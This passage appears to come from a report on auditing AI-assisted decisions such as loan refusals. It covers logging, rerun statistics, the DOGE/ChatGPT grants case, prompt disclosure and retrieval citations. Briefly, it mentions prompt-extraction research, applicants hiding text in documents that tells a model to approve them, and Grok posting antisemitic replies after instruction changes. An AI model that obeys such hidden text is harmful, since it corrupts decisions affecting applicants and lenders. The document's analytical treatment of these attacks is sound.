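To find out why its system rejected an applicant, a lender has to run the application through it again, either unchanged or with something altered. That requires a record of the original decision, and many organisations keep only part of one. Jankov and Piernot (2026) point out in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* that business software often logs an AI service's inputs and outputs but omits the model version, the prompt, the retrieved documents, and the settings and later processing that shaped the result.

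"Running it again" can mean replaying the model's stored responses or calling the model again. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) describes software that replays a run from stored responses, without calling the model. A lender could use such a replay to check whether its parser read the model's answer correctly. But the replay always returns the same answer, so it can't show whether the model would reject the applicant a second time or how it would treat a different file. The lender must call the model again under the original conditions to find that out.

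### What to keep

| Item | What to store | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The exact dated name | The deployer has the name; the provider of a rented model has the weights |
| System prompt | The full text sent that day | Deployer |
| Case file | The file as the model received it, even if someone has since corrected it | Deployer |
| Retrieved passages | Their text, order and document version | Deployer, or the firm that runs its document search |
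| Sampling settings | The values requested and, if known, the values applied | The deployer has the request; the provider knows what its servers did |
| Raw output | Everything the model returned, including failed attempts | Deployer |
| Later processing | The parser's version and the verdict it extracted | Deployer |
| Human action | Who reviewed the case, what they saw and what they changed | Deployer |
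| Computing conditions | The hardware, its numerical configuration and how busy it was | Provider |

A model may not use the settings that were requested. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), which tested models on an economics exam, requested a temperature of 0 on every call. DeepSeek's reasoning model ignored the setting without returning an error, as its documentation warns. A log can also record a setting that was never requested. In Khatchadourian's tests of financial agents, *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026), the requests to Anthropic's models left out the temperature, but the log recorded it as 0.

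Khatchadourian's log also did not show when the software had filled in a default verdict because it could not find a valid one in the model's text. A lender's software that defaulted to "reject" could turn someone down over a formatting error, and only the raw output would reveal the mistake.

The documents a model retrieves can also change between runs. In *LLM Output Drift*, Khatchadourian and Franco (2025) logged which version of the document collection was used and where each retrieved snippet came from, so that an auditor could repeat a run months later. If the lender in the invented case has since rewritten its clause on short employment, a rerun that searches the current policy will test a different decision.

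The model's stated reasons belong in the record as part of its output, but they are backed by a different kind of evidence from the rest. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) labels each field in a trade's record by the kind of evidence behind it. For example, a broker's confirmation supports the number of shares bought, while only the agent's own account supports the rationale.

### What the AI Act adds

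Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. This duty also starts on 2 December 2027 for systems like the lender's, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*. The logs must help identify risks and substantial modifications, and help monitor the system in use. The listed purposes don't include explaining a decision to the person affected. The article lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, so a lender could plausibly comply with a log that lacks the detail needed to reconstruct any refusal.

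Article 19, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires providers to keep these logs for at least six months, to the extent that they control them. Article 26(6) sets the same minimum for deployers. The Act uses "provider" for whoever develops an AI system and puts it into service under its own name, including for its own use. A lender that builds a loan system around a rented model is therefore probably both provider and deployer of that system, with both sets of duties. The company that rents out the model does not become the provider of the loan system, so these articles don't require it to keep records of how its servers processed the lender's requests.

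Six months is only a minimum. A prudent lender would keep the record for as long as the applicant can bring a claim, within the limits data protection law puts on storing her file.

### Why the same input can give different outputs

At a temperature of 0, the software always picks the most probable token, so the same input should produce the same text. Hosted models often produce different text because computers round numbers, which makes the result of a long sum depend on the order of the additions.

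Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. It adds 4 to 1,230, gets 1,234 and rounds that back to 1,230. Adding another 4 gives 1,230 again. But if it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,230 plus 8 rounds to 1,240.

The order of the additions varies mainly because a server handles many customers' requests together in a batch, and it splits up the sums differently depending on the size of the batch. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines, showed that the main cause is not, as was commonly thought, that thousands of processor cores finish at unpredictable times. The same calculation on the same chip gives exactly the same result every time. An applicant's scores therefore depend very slightly on how many other people are using the service at that moment. Usually this makes no difference, but when two tokens are almost level it can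 change which comes out ahead, and all the later text can then change as well.

The company asked a large Qwen model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at a temperature of 0, and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". When the company changed the arithmetic so that batch size no longer affected it, all 1,000 texts were the same. In a test on a smaller model, this fix increased the time for 1,000 requests from 26 seconds to 42. A lender that runs its own model can accept the slowdown, but one that rents a model has to use the service as the provider runs it.

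According to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, reasoning models are especially sensitive to small rounding differences, because one early in a long trace can change the rest of it. Changing the number or type of chips has a similar effect.

Deployers also have less control over randomness than they used to. OpenAI has offered a "seed", a number that fixes the random draws, but according to its guide *Advanced usage*, the results are only "(mostly) deterministic". OpenAI also returns a code that changes when it alters the numerical configuration of its servers, which it says may happen a few times a year. According to *Model deprecations*, Anthropic removed the temperature setting from the 21 October 2026 version of its interface. A lender using such a model cannot switch the randomness off, so it has to measure it.

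### How often repeated runs disagree

Priest (2026), in *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, had GPT-4o mini choose remedies for consumer complaints at a temperature of 0. When the model later decided identical texts again, 97.2% of its decisions matched. Lowering the temperature improves consistency more for some models than for others. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), which used models to grade other models' answers, lowering it from 1 to 0 cut the rate of changed verdicts from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1 mini.

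Repeated runs disagree much more on hard cases. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) gave three models 500 disputes on which American appeal judges had split, asking each model about each dispute 20 times at a temperature of 0. Claude 3.5 named different winners on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4%. These models are now old, but newer ones also vary.

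Gao and Jiang (2026), in *When Hiring Becomes Agent-Mediated*, ran 191 borderline job applications three times each through GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. With a pass mark of 0.75, only 2 applications had mixed outcomes with GPT-5.5 and 5 with Opus, but almost all of the applications scored well below that mark. When the researchers applied a pass mark of about 0.6 to the same stored scores, the mixed cases rose to 15 and 14 because more applicants were now close to the line. A lender can therefore report a very low overall rate of disagreement while deciding some individual cases almost by chance.

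The figures also depend on how many times a researcher repeats each case. In Khatchadourian's tests, all runs of a case agreed in 64% to 100% of cases, depending on the model and task, but some models had three runs per case and others eight. If a model gives one answer 90% of the time and another 10%, three runs will all agree 73% of the time and eight runs only 43%. Extra runs make the estimated rate for a single case more precise without pushing it up or down.

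### The first test of the invented loan case

In the invented case, the lender has a complete record and still has access to the model. It sends the applicant's original file through the system 100 times with the same prompt and policy clause. The model rejects her 84 times and approves her 16 times.

Another 100 runs would probably give a slightly different number. The usual formula for a 95% interval is

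p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the observed rate and n the number of runs. Here it gives 0.84 ± 1.96 × √(0.84 × 0.16 / 100), or 0.84 ± 0.07, an interval of about 77% to 91%. If the lender repeated the whole exercise many times, about 95% of the intervals it calculated would contain the true rate. Halving the width takes four times as many runs.

The formula is unreliable when there are few runs or the rate is close to 0% or 100%. If the model had rejected her in all 16 runs, the formula would give a margin of zero, even though 16 runs can't prove that the model would always reject her. The Wilson interval, which Khatchadourian and Franco use, gives 81% to 100% in that case. For 84 out of 100 it gives 76% to 90%, so the choice of method hardly matters here.

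Neither interval accounts for flaws in how the test is run. If the lender's software returns a stored answer to any repeated request, 100 reruns count as only one. The lender should also spread the runs over several days, because the load on the provider's servers varies, and check that the provider hasn't changed the configuration in the meantime.

The 84% is the baseline for every later test on her file, whether the lender removes part of the prompt, removes a document, or changes her data.

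### What to tell someone who might have been approved

The lender could write: "We ran your unchanged application through our system 100 more times. It rejected you 84 times and approved you 16 times." The 84% measures only how consistently the system rejects this application, not the probability that the rejection was correct or the model's confidence in its decision.

The lender has good reason to tell her, because the Court of Justice requires an explanation of the procedure the lender actually applied, and a random draw was part of that procedure. The reasons in her letter, short employment and existing debt, may help explain why the system usually rejects her, but they were also in the file the 16 times it approved her. The model could probably have justified those approvals just as well. A legal expert who reviewed pairs of contradictory answers for Blair-Stanek and Van Durme found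 none of the analysis unsound. The models had weighed the arguments differently from one run to the next.

Human credit officers are inconsistent too, but an officer shown the same file 100 times would remember it. A lender can easily run the same file through a model 100 times, and if it chooses to rely on a single run, it should be able to defend that choice.

The lender might also worry that the applicant will keep applying. If each attempt has a 16% chance of approval and nothing else changes, four attempts give her about an even chance of at least one approval. But this inconsistency is a flaw in the system, and keeping quiet about it only favours applicants who happen to try again. The lender could instead take the majority decision from five runs, which would cut her chance of approval from 16% to about 3%. Her result would be more predictable, though no more likely to be right, and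 an applicant with a 50% rejection rate would still have a 50% chance of approval.

*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) cites earlier work arguing that decisions are hard to justify if they depend on which of several equally good models an organisation happens to use. The same concern applies to repeated runs of one model. Sixteen approvals don't entitle her to the loan, but they are a strong reason for a person to review her file afresh. One approval in 100 would be a much weaker reason.

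### When the provider has withdrawn the model

Commercial models do not stay available for long. Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November 2026 after two months' notice, and requests to it now fail. OpenAI will shut down GPT-5 on 11 December 2026. It promises six months' notice for generally available models, but announced GPT-4o's shutdown only three months ahead. The two OpenAI models whose decisions Priest tested for a November 2026 study are due to shut down by mid-January 2027. A lender could keep its logs for the full six months and still be unable to rerun them on the model that made the decisions.

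The best time to measure baselines for refusals that people may still challenge is during the notice period, before the model is shut down. After that, whether the lender can rerun a decision depends on the provider. Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists, and OpenAI sometimes offers dedicated capacity after a shutdown date. Neither arrangement gives a rejected applicant a right to a rerun. A lender that uses a model with downloadable weights can keep its own copy.

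Running her file on the replacement model is a poor substitute. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme found only weak correlations (0.12 to 0.18) between different models' stability on the same questions. Even if the new model rejects her 95 times out of 100, the lender learns very little about how close the old decision was.

The stored record still shows whether the parser read the verdict correctly and what the credit officer did. It can also rule out some causes, because a policy clause that never reached the model cannot have influenced it. If the model gave its verdict first and the lender saved the token probabilities that some interfaces provide, the lender may be able to estimate the rejection rate from the original run. But if the model wrote a reasoning trace first, the probability of the final "reject" reflects only the last step, after the trace may already have determined the verdict.

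Without a usable model or earlier test results, the lender cannot establish which facts in her file determined the decision. It can tell her what the model received and what it wrote, admit that it can no longer test the reasons, and offer her a new assessment.

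## Disclosing the prompt

The system prompt is the part of the lender's record that a rejected applicant could most easily read for herself, and there is a strong case for giving it to her. It is the closest thing the system has to a written rule, and it shows what the lender told the model to consider and ignore. Since the lender uses the same prompt for everyone, thousands of other applicants can also learn something about their own cases from one disclosure. If the lender has asked for something unlawful, such as lower marks for people with foreign names, anyone who reads the prompt will see it without running any tests. People who do want to run tests need the prompt to recreate the system.

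A lawsuit over American humanities grants shows how much a prompt can reveal, and also where it stops being informative.

### The humanities grants

In April 2025 the US government ended more than 1,400 grants that the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a federal agency, had awarded to scholars, museums and other institutions. The grants were worth over $100 million. Some recipients and several scholarly associations sued, and on 7 May 2026 a federal judge in New York ruled for them. *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (McMahon, 2026) describes how the government chose which grants to end.

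NEH staff first rated each grant high, medium, low or "N/A" for its connection with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) and other subjects that President Trump's executive orders had targeted. Two men in their twenties from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, then took over. Neither had experience awarding grants. Fox used OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT to look for more grants to end among those the staff had rated N/A. He submitted a short description of each grant with the question "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" In the rest of the prompt, he instructed ChatGPT to respond factually in less than 120 characters, starting with "Yes." or "No." followed by a brief explanation.

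That was the whole prompt. Fox did not define DEI, and the government admitted that he was unsure how ChatGPT interpreted the term. He and Cavanaugh looked only at the grant descriptions in a spreadsheet, never at the applications.

| Grant | ChatGPT's answer | ChatGPT's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| An edition of surviving laws from ancient Rome | Yes | It helps people understand Roman history and law |
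| Restoring a Dutch colonial house in Albany, New York | Yes | It celebrates Dutch colonial architecture and culture |
| Digitising old radio broadcasts of Boston Pops concerts | Yes | It shares valuable cultural heritage |
| Discussions about Chinese American veterans | Yes | It recognises their contributions and experiences |
| Discussions of war literature with veterans and others in West Texas | No | It focuses on veterans |

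Fox copied the explanations word for word into a column headed "DEI Rationale" and combined them with the staff's ratings to make lists of grants to cancel. He described ChatGPT's answers as an "intermediary step", but neither he nor the government could point to a grant he had kept after disagreeing with ChatGPT. The NEH's acting chairman, Michael McDonald, received the lists without being told that ChatGPT had written the explanations. He asked DOGE to spare the grants whose rationale clearly showed no DEI component, but Fox and Cavanaugh refused. McMahon counted 1,057 grants that DOGE labelled as DEI and ended.

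The recipients learned none of this from their letters. One version of the notice told them that their grants no longer served the agency's needs and priorities, and that the NEH was redirecting its money to further the President's agenda. It mentioned neither DEI nor ChatGPT. The government then gave the court 27 documents as the record of its decision, and those didn't mention AI either. Only after the judge ordered a fuller search in December 2025 did it hand over about 3,700 more, which revealed the prompt. The spreadsheets have been public since 6 March 2026, according to ACLS's *Federal Judge Rules to Restore National Endowment of the Arts Funding* (2026). (ACLS, the American Council of Learned Societies, is one of the plaintiffs.)

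The fuller record changed the case. In July 2025 the plaintiffs had not persuaded the judge that they would probably win their claim that DOGE had no authority to end the grants, but in 2026 they won it. They also won their claim that the government had punished grant-holders for their viewpoints, and a new claim that it had discriminated by race, sex, religion and other protected characteristics.

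The prompt was important evidence on viewpoint. It asked whether a grant related "at all" to DEI, which McMahon called a "purely ideological filter". She also noticed that Fox had not told ChatGPT to avoid relying on protected characteristics. When a lawyer asked whether he had done anything to stop it discriminating by race, he answered "No."

The government argued that ChatGPT was responsible for any viewpoint discrimination. The judge rejected this argument because DOGE had chosen the tool, written the question and adopted the answers, which made the classifications the government's own. The constitutional rules in the case bind public bodies, not private lenders, but the point about responsibility doesn't seem to depend on those rules. A lender that blamed its model for refusing a loan should expect a court to respond similarly.

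The judge permanently barred the government from enforcing the terminations, and the government appealed on 6 July 2026, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*. On appeal, the Second Circuit is considering whether the terminations violated the right to equal protection, according to the Constitutional Accountability Center's *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald*.

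### How far the grants prompt explains the answers

The prompt is very good evidence of what DOGE was looking for. Fox and Cavanaugh defended the cuts as part of an effort to reduce the federal deficit, according to ABC News' *Judge says DOGE grant terminations are unlawful and 'troubling'* (2026), and the government's lawyers told the court that the government wanted to reward merit and reduce waste. But DOGE did not ask ChatGPT about cost, merit or waste in the prompt.

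The prompt is much worse at explaining the answers. Nobody who read the question could have predicted a "Yes" for the Roman laws and a "No" for the readers in West Texas. The difference came from ChatGPT's weights, and Fox didn't know what it was. McMahon suspected that ChatGPT had inferred that DOGE wanted reasons to cancel grants and had supplied them. That is plausible, since the words "at all" encourage a "Yes", but it is a guess about the cause. A tester could check it by asking whether DEI was a *main purpose* of each grant and counting how many answers changed.

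She was more confident about the two veterans' projects, and concluded that the difference between them was ethnicity. She is probably right, because ChatGPT's explanation mentioned that the veterans were Chinese American, and Fox testified that he thought a focus on one race made another grant DEI. But the descriptions also differed in other ways. One mentioned recognising the veterans' service, while the other proposed reading comics and poems about war. A clean test would be to change only "Chinese American" to "West Texan" in the first description and ask again.

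The prompt shows that Fox told ChatGPT to begin with its verdict, so unless the model wrote a reasoning trace first, the explanation came too late to affect the answer. The "DEI Rationales" may still describe the real causes, but the court did not need to decide whether they did, because DOGE had adopted them as its own reasons and Fox defended several of them under oath.

It isn't clear how often ChatGPT's answer changed what happened to a grant. Cavanaugh confirmed that a grant with a "Yes" had no chance of being spared, but DOGE also cancelled most of the others. It put about 1,477 grants on its cancellation lists and spared only about 40 from the Biden years. If 1,057 of the cancelled grants had the DEI label, roughly 420 did not, which means DOGE cancelled about 91% of the unlabelled grants (420 out of 460).

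The judge found that DOGE had ended the 1,057 grants because of the DEI label alone. That may accurately describe the officials' reasons, but many of the grants probably would have been cancelled even without the label. This made little legal difference, because the other ground for cancelling them was that the Biden administration had awarded them, and she held that this was unconstitutional too.

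DOGE also filtered the descriptions by keyword. Fox had searched them for words such as "tribal", "immigrants" and "gay", which he listed in a spreadsheet under the heading "Detection Codes". Someone who obtained only the ChatGPT prompt would have missed what may be the clearest evidence of discrimination in the case.

### Other prompts in public

In June 2025 the news organisation ProPublica published prompts that a DOGE engineer had written to find contracts that the Department of Veterans Affairs could cancel. The engineer had a model label each contract "munchable" or not. The prompts exempted direct patient care, while munchable contracts included diversity initiatives, work several layers removed from veterans' care, and anything the department's own employees could easily do instead. These criteria are closer to a real rule than Fox's question, and a reader can dispute each one. A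 reader could object, for example, that a contract doesn't normally record whether the department has spare staff, so the model had to guess.

ProPublica also obtained the program's code and found that the software passed only the first 10,000 characters of each contract to the model, so the model assessed long contracts on their opening pages alone. The model also misestimated the value of many contracts, putting about 1,100 of them at $34 million each, although some were worth as little as $35,000. If a deployer published its instructions but not the code that prepares the model's input, faults like these could go undiscovered.

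Some companies publish prompts voluntarily. xAI began publishing the system prompts of its chatbot Grok in May 2025, after Grok had brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the prompt. In July Grok posted antisemitic messages, and many observers blamed a published instruction not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. xAI deleted that instruction, but a few days later it blamed different ones, which a software update had brought back from old code. One of these was to reflect the tone of the post Grok was answering. xAI had identified them by removing parts of the instructions to see what changed. If xAI's account is right, the observers who relied on the published prompt blamed the wrong instruction.

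American procurement policy also treats disclosing prompts as a form of transparency. An executive order of July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, requires that the language models agencies buy be ideologically neutral, or at least that vendors disclose any ideological judgements built into them. Vendors can meet the disclosure requirement by sharing the system prompt, among other documents, and the order directs officials to avoid demanding the weights where practicable. The order gives rejected applicants no rights, but it suggests that its drafters considered a prompt much less sensitive than the weights.

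### Wording, disobedience and hidden instructions

A written rule is useful to the people it affects only if the decision-maker follows it roughly as they would expect. There are several reasons to doubt that language models do this.

Models can react to details that no human reader would notice. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, from 2023, Sclar and colleagues kept the words of their prompts the same and changed only the formatting, such as spacing, capital letters and the punctuation after a label. The accuracy of one model, LLaMA-2-13B, varied by as much as 76 percentage points. That model is very old now, and a swing that large would be surprising in a current one, but the finding is a good reason to disclose the exact text that the model received. If a lender tidies up its prompt for its website, the published version may differ slightly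 from the one it used.

Models also fail to follow some instructions. *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (Jaroslawicz et al., 2025) tested this by asking models to write a business report that included every word on a list. When the list had 500 words, the best model included 68% of them. The invented lender's prompt has only three instructions, so it should not have this problem yet, but prompts tend to grow as staff add instructions in response to mistakes.

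Anyone can check whether a report contains a required word, but there is no such check for the lender's instruction to "be cautious with irregular income". The lender never decided whether rejecting 60% of freelancers, for example, would be too cautious, so neither the applicant nor a judge could use the prompt to show that the model had got her case wrong.

Instructions to be fair have had mixed results. In *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (2023), Tamkin and colleagues at Anthropic had Claude 2 make 70 kinds of decision about people. It treated some demographic groups differently, but the differences shrank considerably when the researchers added statements to the prompt, such as a reminder that discrimination is illegal. In some later hiring experiments, anti-bias instructions failed. An instruction like "disregard where the applicant lives" might therefore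 work completely, partly or not at all, and people can't tell which from reading the prompt.

Finally, the lender's prompt may be only one of several sets of instructions. The provider may add its own, and so may a software firm that sells the lender a finished product. Neumann and colleagues point out in *Position is Power* (2025) that each party can add instructions without seeing the others', and that the people affected see none of these instructions. They gave six commercial models information about 50 demographic groups, sometimes in the system prompt and sometimes in the user's message. The position alone changed how the models described people and what they decided about them.

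A useful disclosure should show whether each part of the text was in the system prompt or a user message. Two lenders could use identical words, but their systems might treat an applicant differently if one lender puts her file in the system prompt and the other sends it as a user message.

Some of the provider's rules aren't in any prompt. OpenAI's *Model Spec*, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, places OpenAI's own rules above a developer's instructions, and the developer's above a user's. The company trains its models to follow that order. A provider could also have trained a model to be wary of encouraging people into debt, which might make it harsher on loan applicants than the lender intended. Even if the lender disclosed everything it had written in the prompt, the applicant would not learn about that training.

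### Two tests of the loan prompt

In the invented case, someone who read the lender's prompt and knew that the system had rejected the applicant would probably suspect that the instruction to be cautious with irregular income caused the rejection, because eight months in a job could easily look like an unsettled working life.

The lender deletes that instruction, keeps her file, the policy clause and the model the same, and runs the case 100 times. The model rejects her 79 times, compared with 84 times under the full prompt. For a difference between two rejection rates, the usual 95% interval is

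(p₁ − p₂) ± 1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) / n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂) / n₂)

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates and n₁ and n₂ the numbers of runs. Here it gives 0.05 ± 0.11, or about −6 to +16 percentage points. Zero is well inside the interval, so chance could explain the difference.

The instruction may still have had an effect, because a difference of 10 or even 15 points also fits the result. If the true difference were 5 points, the lender would need more than 900 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The lender might reasonably decide that this isn't worth the money, but then it should tell her that the test was inconclusive.

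Even a very precise result of zero could have two explanations. Nothing in her file states that her income is irregular, so the instruction may not apply to her, though it might matter a great deal to a freelancer. Or the model may treat irregular income cautiously even without the instruction, in which case deleting the sentence leaves that caution in place. The lender could get some idea of which is right by replacing the sentence with its opposite, an instruction to treat irregular income like any other, and running the case again.

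For the second test, the lender restores the full prompt and sends the same input to a newer model. The newer model rejects her 52 times out of 100, while the older model rejected her 84 times out of 100 with the identical prompt. The drop of 32 points has a confidence interval of about 20 to 44, so chance is not a reasonable explanation.

The prompt therefore can't fully explain why the system rejected her. If the lender discloses it, it should also name the exact model version, because another version could reach a different decision from the same prompt.

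The prompt shows what the lender asked the model to do. Here, the lender told it to ignore the applicant's address, which counts in the lender's favour if she accuses it of deliberately rejecting people from her district. An instruction to mark that district down would count heavily against the lender, even if tests later showed that the model had ignored the instruction. The prompt doesn't show whether her postcode affected the decision.

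### Gaming and trade secrets

Deployers have two common objections to publishing their prompts. The first is that people will tailor their applications to the prompt. How serious this is depends on what the system judges. An applicant who learns that a lender considers existing debt can pay some of it off, which is what the lender wants. If she lies about her debt, the lender can catch her by checking her credit record, which it should do anyway. SCHUFA accepted this risk when it published its points table.

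The objection is stronger when a model judges free text that nobody verifies. One grant that DOGE cancelled would have helped a whaling museum create an "inclusive" exhibition around a whale skeleton, and ChatGPT's explanation mentioned that word. If the museum had known the prompt, it could have deleted the word and might have got a "No" for the same exhibition. But a system whose answer depends on one adjective is unreliable even when the prompt is secret. Secrecy mainly helps applicants who guess the right vocabulary or can pay a consultant who knows it.

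There is a stronger case for keeping fraud checks secret. If a prompt lists the signs of a forged payslip, publishing it would help forgers and do little for honest applicants. A lender can keep those instructions separate and disclose the ones about creditworthiness. The lender also has to guard against applicants who hide text in a document telling the model to approve them. Seeing the prompt might help them word the hidden text better, but they can try this without seeing it, so the lender needs a defence either way.

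The second objection is that a prompt is a trade secret. Some prompts could qualify, such as one with dozens of worked examples that a firm has spent months testing. Under the GDPR, an authority or court would then decide how much the applicant may see. In many cases the firm could disclose its criteria and withhold the examples. But the examples may influence the model more than the criteria do, so a court should look at both before agreeing to partial disclosure.

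Short and obvious prompts have a much weaker claim to secrecy. Lenders are ordinarily cautious about irregular income, so a competitor would gain nothing from learning that one lender's prompt recommends it. Prompts are also hard to keep secret when the public can chat with the model. *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models*, by Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito, first released in 2023, showed that simple requests often got models to reveal their prompts. Loan applicants normally can't chat with the lender's model, so its prompt would be safer, but a firm that uses the same text in a public chatbot will struggle to argue that it has protected its secret.

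Routine disclosure could give deployers a reason to keep their prompts bland and put their real criteria somewhere else, such as in a keyword list or the documents that the system retrieves. The invented lender's prompt does not mention short employment; that rule is in the policy clause that the system retrieved.

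## Disclosing the retrieved documents

The clause on jobs held for under 12 months reached the model because a search program picked it out of the lender's documents. If the search had picked a different clause, the same model with the same prompt might have approved the loan. The applicant therefore has good reason to ask how the search works as well as what it found.

### How the search picks a passage

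Before any applications arrive, the lender's software cuts its policies into passages and runs each one through an embedding model, which turns text into a vector, a list of perhaps a thousand numbers. Texts on similar subjects get similar vectors. When an application comes in, the software turns the case file, or a query based on it, into a vector too and scores every passage against it. A common score is the cosine similarity:

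similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Here a · b means multiplying the matching numbers in the two vectors and adding up the products, and |a| and |b| are the vectors' lengths. For example, with vectors of two numbers, a query of (3, 4) and a passage of (4, 3) score 24 / 25 = 0.96, while the same query and a passage of (5, 0) score 15 / 25 = 0.60. The software ranks the passages by score and keeps the top few.

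This calculation does not check whether a passage applies to the case. Suppose the lender's policy also exempted people who moved straight from one permanent job to another, and the search kept only the best match. If the 12-month rule scored 0.81 and the exemption 0.79, the model would receive the rule without the exemption. An applicant could be refused the loan because of this small difference in scores, and neither the prompt nor the refusal letter would show it.

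Real systems make similar omissions. *CA-RAG* (2026) reports that when software wrote a section on passing data to third parties, standard retrieval often found general data-sharing policies but missed the linked safeguards. Similarity scores also handle exclusions poorly. *E-SENS* (Kim, Myung and Han, 2026) points out that a query excluding a topic still names it, so the search may favour passages about that topic. *Retrieval Improvements Do Not Guarantee Better Answers* (2026) describes a search that returned a West Virginia bill for a question about Virginia's AI policies. A lender that operates in several countries could apply the wrong country's policy in the same way.

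Keeping more passages helps but doesn't guarantee that the model receives both a rule and its exemption. *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* (2025) proves that, for vectors of any fixed length, some collections contain combinations of documents that no query can return together as the top results. The proof can't be used to predict which kinds of combination will fail. A highly ranked passage may also be left out for lack of space. *SPIRE* (2026) gives the example of repeated titles and headings using up the space allowed, so that the passage containing the answer never reaches the model.

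### The store, the passages and their influence

The lender could disclose its whole document store, the passages that reached the model, or the passages that influenced the decision.

An applicant needs to see at least part of the document store to spot a missing exemption. If she saw only the 12-month rule, she would probably take it for the complete policy. But the store may run to thousands of pages, so a list of the passages that ranked just below the retrieval cutoff would often be more useful than the whole store.

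The lender can easily disclose the passages that reached the model if it saved them with the decision. They show what the model's input included, but they may not have affected its output.

Some systems also rewrite what they find. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes a British tool that finds and summarises country policy information for staff who decide asylum claims. A legal opinion reported by EIN, an immigration law information service, stresses that the tool gives decision-makers new text and so filters the original sources. The asylum seeker would need to see the summary as well as the original passages, because the official may have read only the summary.

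### Why a citation does not prove influence

A lender could ask the model to cite the clause it relied on, and anyone could then check that the clause supports the stated reason. But a citation can pass that check and still be misleading. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss et al., 2024) calls a citation correct if the document supports the statement, and faithful only if the document also helped cause the statement. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means answering with the help of retrieved text.) For example, a model can answer from its training that Berlin is the capital of Germany, then cite a document that happens to agree. A reader could not tell this answer from one the model had taken from the document.

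Researchers tested Command R+, which Cohere had trained to cite its sources. They copied a short phrase from each of its answers into a document that didn't support the answer, then asked the question again. The model cited the altered document 12% of the time if it was a random one, and 57% of the time if the model had earlier judged it relevant but not cited it. The paper's summary says that up to 57% of citations were unfaithful. That overstates the result, because the figure measures how often the model cited altered documents from one selected group, not how many ordinary citations are unfaithful.

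Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, and also checked what it cited when they planted nothing. The planted text drew the citation for 9% to 15% of claims on three sets of Wikipedia-based questions, and for 3% on a set based on web pages. In one case, the model had correctly cited an article about Heath Ledger for the statement that he played the Joker. After the researchers added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model cited that summary instead. Three versions of the model trained further with rewards for correct answers did no better.

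*How Do LLMs Cite?* (Van Dort and Heuss, 2026) found a possible reason inside another small model, Llama-3.1-8B. Whether the model added a citation depended heavily on the same name appearing in both the question and the document, and this matching can run separately from the process that produces the answer.

These experiments show that citations can attach to the wrong passage, but not where the answers came from. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, changed a fact, typically a date, wherever it appeared in the retrieved passages and asked again. If the model still gave the original date, they concluded that it was answering from its training. This happened for between 1.2% and 15.7% of claims in six small models. The four larger ones attached a citation to at least 89% of those claims, even though the altered passages now contradicted them. Software that checks whether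 a passage supports a claim was no better than chance at finding these cases. (An earlier version of the test left the true date in some passages' titles, which roughly doubled the rates. A lender that edits a clause for a test should edit its heading too.)

Still, the models followed the altered text at least 84% of the time, so the supplied documents usually influenced their answers. A strict prompt may strengthen this influence. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) reports that a model told to answer only from the supplied text declined to answer in all 147 runs with off-topic passages.

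These were all factual questions, but a loan decision calls for judgement. The model has presumably learned from its training that lenders distrust short employment, and might count it against an applicant with or without the clause. The lender could test this by changing "12 months" to "6 months" in the clause. If the model still rejected an applicant with 8 months in her job and cited the clause, the citation would clearly be wrong.

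### Measuring the influence of each passage

A removal test can show whether a passage mattered, but testing many passages one at a time takes many runs. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, named the general problem context attribution and proposed a cheaper method:

1. Divide the retrieved text into pieces, such as sentences or passages.
2. Delete a random subset, giving each piece an even chance of staying, and have the model calculate the probability p that it would write its original answer from what is left.
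3. Repeat this for other random subsets, and convert each p to log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), which can take any value and so suit a straight-line model better than probabilities do.
4. Fit the line: log-odds ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ.

Here vᵢ is 1 if piece i was kept and 0 if it was removed, b is a constant, and the weight wᵢ is the piece's score. A large positive weight means the piece made the answer more likely. The fitting method, LASSO, sets most weights to zero. This works because a typical statement depends on only a few sentences. In one example, 32 runs were enough to score 98 sentences. The same procedure can score the prompt and the case file.

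The lender would need to adapt the method slightly. Step 2 requires the probabilities of individual tokens with and without the retrieved text, which closed frontier models don't expose, according to Abbas and colleagues. It also measures the probability of the exact original wording, whereas the applicant cares about the verdict. The lender can solve both problems by running the model many times with the text and many times without it, then counting the rejections in each case, although this costs more.

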